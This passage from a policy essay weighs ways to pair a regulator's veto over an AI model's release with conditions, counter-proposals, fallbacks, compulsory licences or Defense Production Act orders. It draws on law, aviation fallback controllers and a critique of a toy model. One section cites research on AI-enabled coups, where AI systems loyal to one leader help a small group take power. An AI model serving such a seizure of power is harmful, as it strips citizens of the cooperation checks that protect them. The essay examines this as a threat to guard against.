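States can do this under section 401, because their conditions become binding terms of the federal licence. In the 1990s a Washington utility wanted to build a hydroelectric dam that would have diverted water from a stretch of the Dosewallips River. The state required the utility to leave enough water there for salmon and steelhead trout. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in 1994, so the state could protect the fish without refusing the dam.

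A regulator could similarly license the flaw-finding model on condition that only vetted defenders get access for the first six months. An eager developer would probably accept. The regulator could also require free access for hospitals and enforce that promise later, if it had staff to check. But a reluctant developer could turn down the licence, and then the conditions would have no effect.

### A right to put forward an alternative

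In Illinois, the governor can return a bill to the legislature with specific changes. If a majority in each house accepts them, the changed bill becomes law. Legislators can also override the governor with a three-fifths vote in each house or let the bill die.

A right to propose an alternative weakens the developer's control of the agenda. On the earlier scale of permissiveness, the developer wants 8 and the regulator wants 2. If a block leads to 0, a developer facing an ordinary veto can get 4. But if the regulator can answer with its own plan, and the developer must choose between that plan and the default of 0, the regulator can get 2 because the developer prefers 2 to 0.

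The right to make the final offer also helps the regulator if a block leads to 10. An ordinary veto is worthless in that case, and the result is 8. With the final offer, the regulator can get 6, because the developer likes 6 as much as 10. But if a block leads to 7, the developer won't accept anything lower, so the result is 7 with or without this right.

The regulator could use a counter-proposal to add a Kenyan hospital network to the list of defenders. It would need to know whether the hospitals could keep their access secure, which is harder than spotting a reckless plan. The regulator could also add something unrelated, as Illinois Governor Bruce Rauner did in 2018 when he returned a bill on waiting periods for gun purchases and added the death penalty for some murders. Legislators didn't adopt his addition, and a reluctant developer could likewise reject a proposed list of defenders.

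### A fallback that is ready before the block

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but that they can't prove safe. In the Simplex architecture, they pair it with a simpler controller that they trust. A decision module monitors the machine and switches control to the simpler controller when danger is near. *S3A* (2012) describes the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions its use in pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

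The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states where this is possible recoverable. Being safe at the moment isn't enough, since an aircraft diving at the ground may be undamaged but already too low to pull up.

A common way to time the switch is to leave a margin for how far the machine could move before the next check. Suppose an aircraft can dive at up to 100 metres per second, needs 300 metres to pull up, and has a monitor that checks its height every half second. It could fall 50 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over at any height below

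$$300 + 100 \times 0.5 = 350 \text{ metres}$$

The F-16 fighter has a fallback of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which takes over and performs a preset roll and pull. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback, a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747 that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

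A fallback does useful work only if its designers build it to. The F-16's manoeuvre keeps the plane from hitting the ground but doesn't complete the mission, whereas an airliner on its simpler controls can still carry its passengers.

The fallback must also be trustworthy. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Needless switching between controllers is another problem, which the variant described in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to avoid by having the safe controller send some information to the complex one.

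Regulators have a fallback for failed banks. When they closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved the bank's deposits into a temporary "bridge bank" that opened the following Monday. The agency could do this because it already had the legal power, staff and access to money.

For the flaw-finding model, the developer could agree before training that if general release is blocked, vetted defenders will get access through a dedicated service. An independent trustee would hold a copy of the weights and have chips, staff and a list of customers ready, so a reluctant developer couldn't shelve the model after a block. The developer might refuse to sign the agreement, so a funder or cloud provider might have to insist on it before training. The trustee's copy would also give thieves another target.

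Under this agreement, a refusal would also be an order to start the service, so a holder that preferred the service to general release could block even a safe launch to get it. The holder therefore shouldn't run the service or choose its customers by itself.

### Compulsory licences

A patent is a veto-only right. Its owner can stop others from making an invention but doesn't have to make it. International trade rules let a government license someone else to use the invention without the owner's consent, in return for adequate payment. That person normally has to try to negotiate with the owner first, though a government can waive this in an emergency.

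India granted its first such licence in 2012, for Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and the patent office found that the company wasn't meeting patients' reasonable needs. The office allowed the Indian company Natco to sell the drug for no more than 8,880 rupees a month and required it to pay Bayer a 6 per cent royalty.

The licence removed Bayer's veto but didn't require Bayer to produce anything. It helped patients because Natco knew how to make the drug. A licence for another company to run the flaw-finding model wouldn't be enough, because that company would also need the weights. Patent holders have to explain how their inventions work, but developers can keep weights secret. The government would need a further power to take the weights or make the developer hand them over.

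### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the US president direct private companies for national defence. It once included a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let this expire in 1953. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the powers that remain in Title I of the Act:

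- Under a priority order, a company must serve the government before its other customers. Agencies use these orders regularly, including for software.
- The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on conditions he considers necessary. Governments used these broader powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but courts have hardly tested them.

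Title I has limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Title III is less coercive, since it lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments. A developer might serve defenders willingly if it were paid enough.

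Rozenshtein considers whether the Act could compel Anthropic to supply a changed model. One demand the government might have made was for Claude without the contractual limits on use. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it didn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

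A demand to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because the retrained model looks like a new product. A federal regulation lets companies reject orders for an item they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But courts are sceptical when agencies claim sweeping powers under unclear laws, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

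In a similar case, a New York magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. That case arose under the All Writs Act, which gives the government weaker grounds to compel a company than the Defense Production Act would. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped its 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court settled these questions.

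By the same reasoning, if a developer already sold the flaw-finding model to some defenders, the government could probably order it to give a power company priority access, since the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence. A developer that had shelved the model could argue that it didn't supply the item at all. A version retrained to refuse requests for working attacks would be a new product. The Act is therefore most reliable where defenders need it least, because a developer is already serving them.

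Congress may narrow Title I. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would allow Title I to be used only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This could hinder defenders, who want to fix flaws before an emergency. The Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September, but The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding law extended them.

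Even with access to the model, defenders may not fix anything. The Treasury Department's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, pairs companies and infrastructure operators with government agencies to find and patch flaws. Industry groups warn in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that the clearinghouse depends on a law protecting companies that share information about flaws. Congress extended that law only into December.

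### The case for leaving a veto bare

Some proposals would give the government little more than a power to stop deployments. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Its plan also includes incident reporting and liability rules, but no duty to supply.

Someone with only a veto needs to know less, because they only have to judge whether a proposal is worse than the default outcome. An official who ordered a developer to supply the flaw-finding model would also have to decide who should get it, how to keep it secure and what other work the developer should give up.

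Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788). He accepted that "the power of preventing bad laws includes that of preventing good ones", but he thought the country suffered from too many laws that changed too often. Stopping a number of bad laws would therefore justify losing a few good ones. He also expected presidents to use the veto too rarely, since even British kings hesitated to refuse a bill from Parliament.

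The veto that Hamilton defended came with conditions. The Constitution requires the president to give written objections and to act within ten days, not counting Sundays, and two-thirds of each house can override him. Hamilton thought the override would make presidents more willing to use the veto, because they wouldn't be claiming the last word. His argument also assumes that blocking a bill leaves the law as it was. But blocking one developer's model can't keep the danger posed by attackers at its previous level, because other developers can release similar models.

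The better argument for a bare veto is that it's hard to seize power with one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have needed until now. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, and about a few people having exclusive access to dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

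A duty to supply could make it easier to misuse control over AI. A president who can order a developer to supply hospitals might also order it to supply a loyal security service and give that service priority over everyone else. Someone with only a veto can't give either order.

But a veto can concentrate power if its holder already has a strong model. Suppose an intelligence agency uses the flaw-finding model and can also block wider access to it. The agency can then keep the model to itself, and hospitals can't use it to find the flaws that the agency might be exploiting. A bare veto is much safer if its holder has no private use for what it blocks.

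### Selling a refusal

A veto holder can also trade its approval for something unrelated to the danger. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government had restricted those chips partly because China's military might use them, and a payment does nothing to reduce that risk. By selling approvals, the holder of a veto-only right can obtain money or favours that no law lets it demand.

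American property law has a partial remedy, which is that a condition on a permit has to serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing it. James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a bungalow on a California beach with a larger house. The state's coastal commission said the house would block the public's view of the sea, but offered a permit if the Nollans let people walk across their part of the beach. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission in 1987 because a path along the beach did nothing for the view from the road.

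If lawmakers applied this rule to vetoes over AI, a regulator that blocked the flaw-finding model because attackers might misuse it could ask for better screening of users, but not for a share of the profits or a favour to a political party. Judges could enforce the rule only if the regulator had to give reasons and the developer could appeal. These mild additions make a veto harder to abuse, and there is little reason to leave them out.

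A duty to supply a model calls for much more caution than a veto. It would be safer to let a regulator block a model's release but require a court or another independent body to approve any order to supply one.

### What "Dial E" assumes

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which proposes institutional vetoes over military uses of AI research, includes several of the milder additions. Sahoo and colleagues sketch a university committee of eight that includes researchers, ethicists, a lawyer and community representatives. Five votes would block a transfer. The committee would have to decide within 30 days, publish its decisions and reconsider each veto every year. Researchers could appeal to a separate board. The sample charter sets no penalty or default decision if the committee misses its deadline.

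They support the proposal with a toy model of institutions that compete for military funding. Each institution chooses a level of restraint $r$ between 0 and 1. With the model's default numbers, its payoff without a veto is

$$U = 0.8(1-r)\bar r + 0.3r - 0.6r^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average restraint of its competitors. The first part is the advantage from military work, which is larger when competitors hold back. The second is the prestige from behaving ethically, and the third is the cost of restraint. If every institution responds as well as it can to the others, restraint settles at

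$$r^* = \frac{0.3}{2 \times 0.6 + 0.8} = 0.15$$

With a veto, the model sets restraint equal to the level the veto enforces. Nobody in the model evades the veto, lobbies against it or moves the work elsewhere. The model also sets enforceability, or how far anyone can be held responsible, to 1 under a veto, compared with about 0.13 without one in a chain of six actors.

These assumptions produce nearly all the benefit. If an institution carries out a full ethics review, harm in the model, on a scale from 0 to 100, is about 98 without a veto and 10 with a veto whose enforceability is 0.9. If enforceability stayed at 0.13 under the veto, harm would be about 88. The model therefore illustrates what a perfectly enforced veto would do, but it isn't evidence that a real veto would work.

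Under the payoff equation, a veto that doesn't cover every institution can also make those outside it less restrained. If an institution outside the veto competes with others whose restraint is 0.9, their restraint makes military work more profitable for it. Its best choice is then a restraint of 0, compared with 0.15 when nobody has a veto.

Sahoo and colleagues recognise that competitors can undercut an institution that holds back. They suggest that government agencies give research grants only to institutions that have a veto committee, which could bind many American universities at once. This condition wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory or a defence company that paid for its own research.

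The most practical precedent Sahoo and colleagues offer is the institutional review board, which can stop a medical study before it starts. But as they point out, a board has no say over what others do with the published results, and the military uses they want to prevent often happen after publication.
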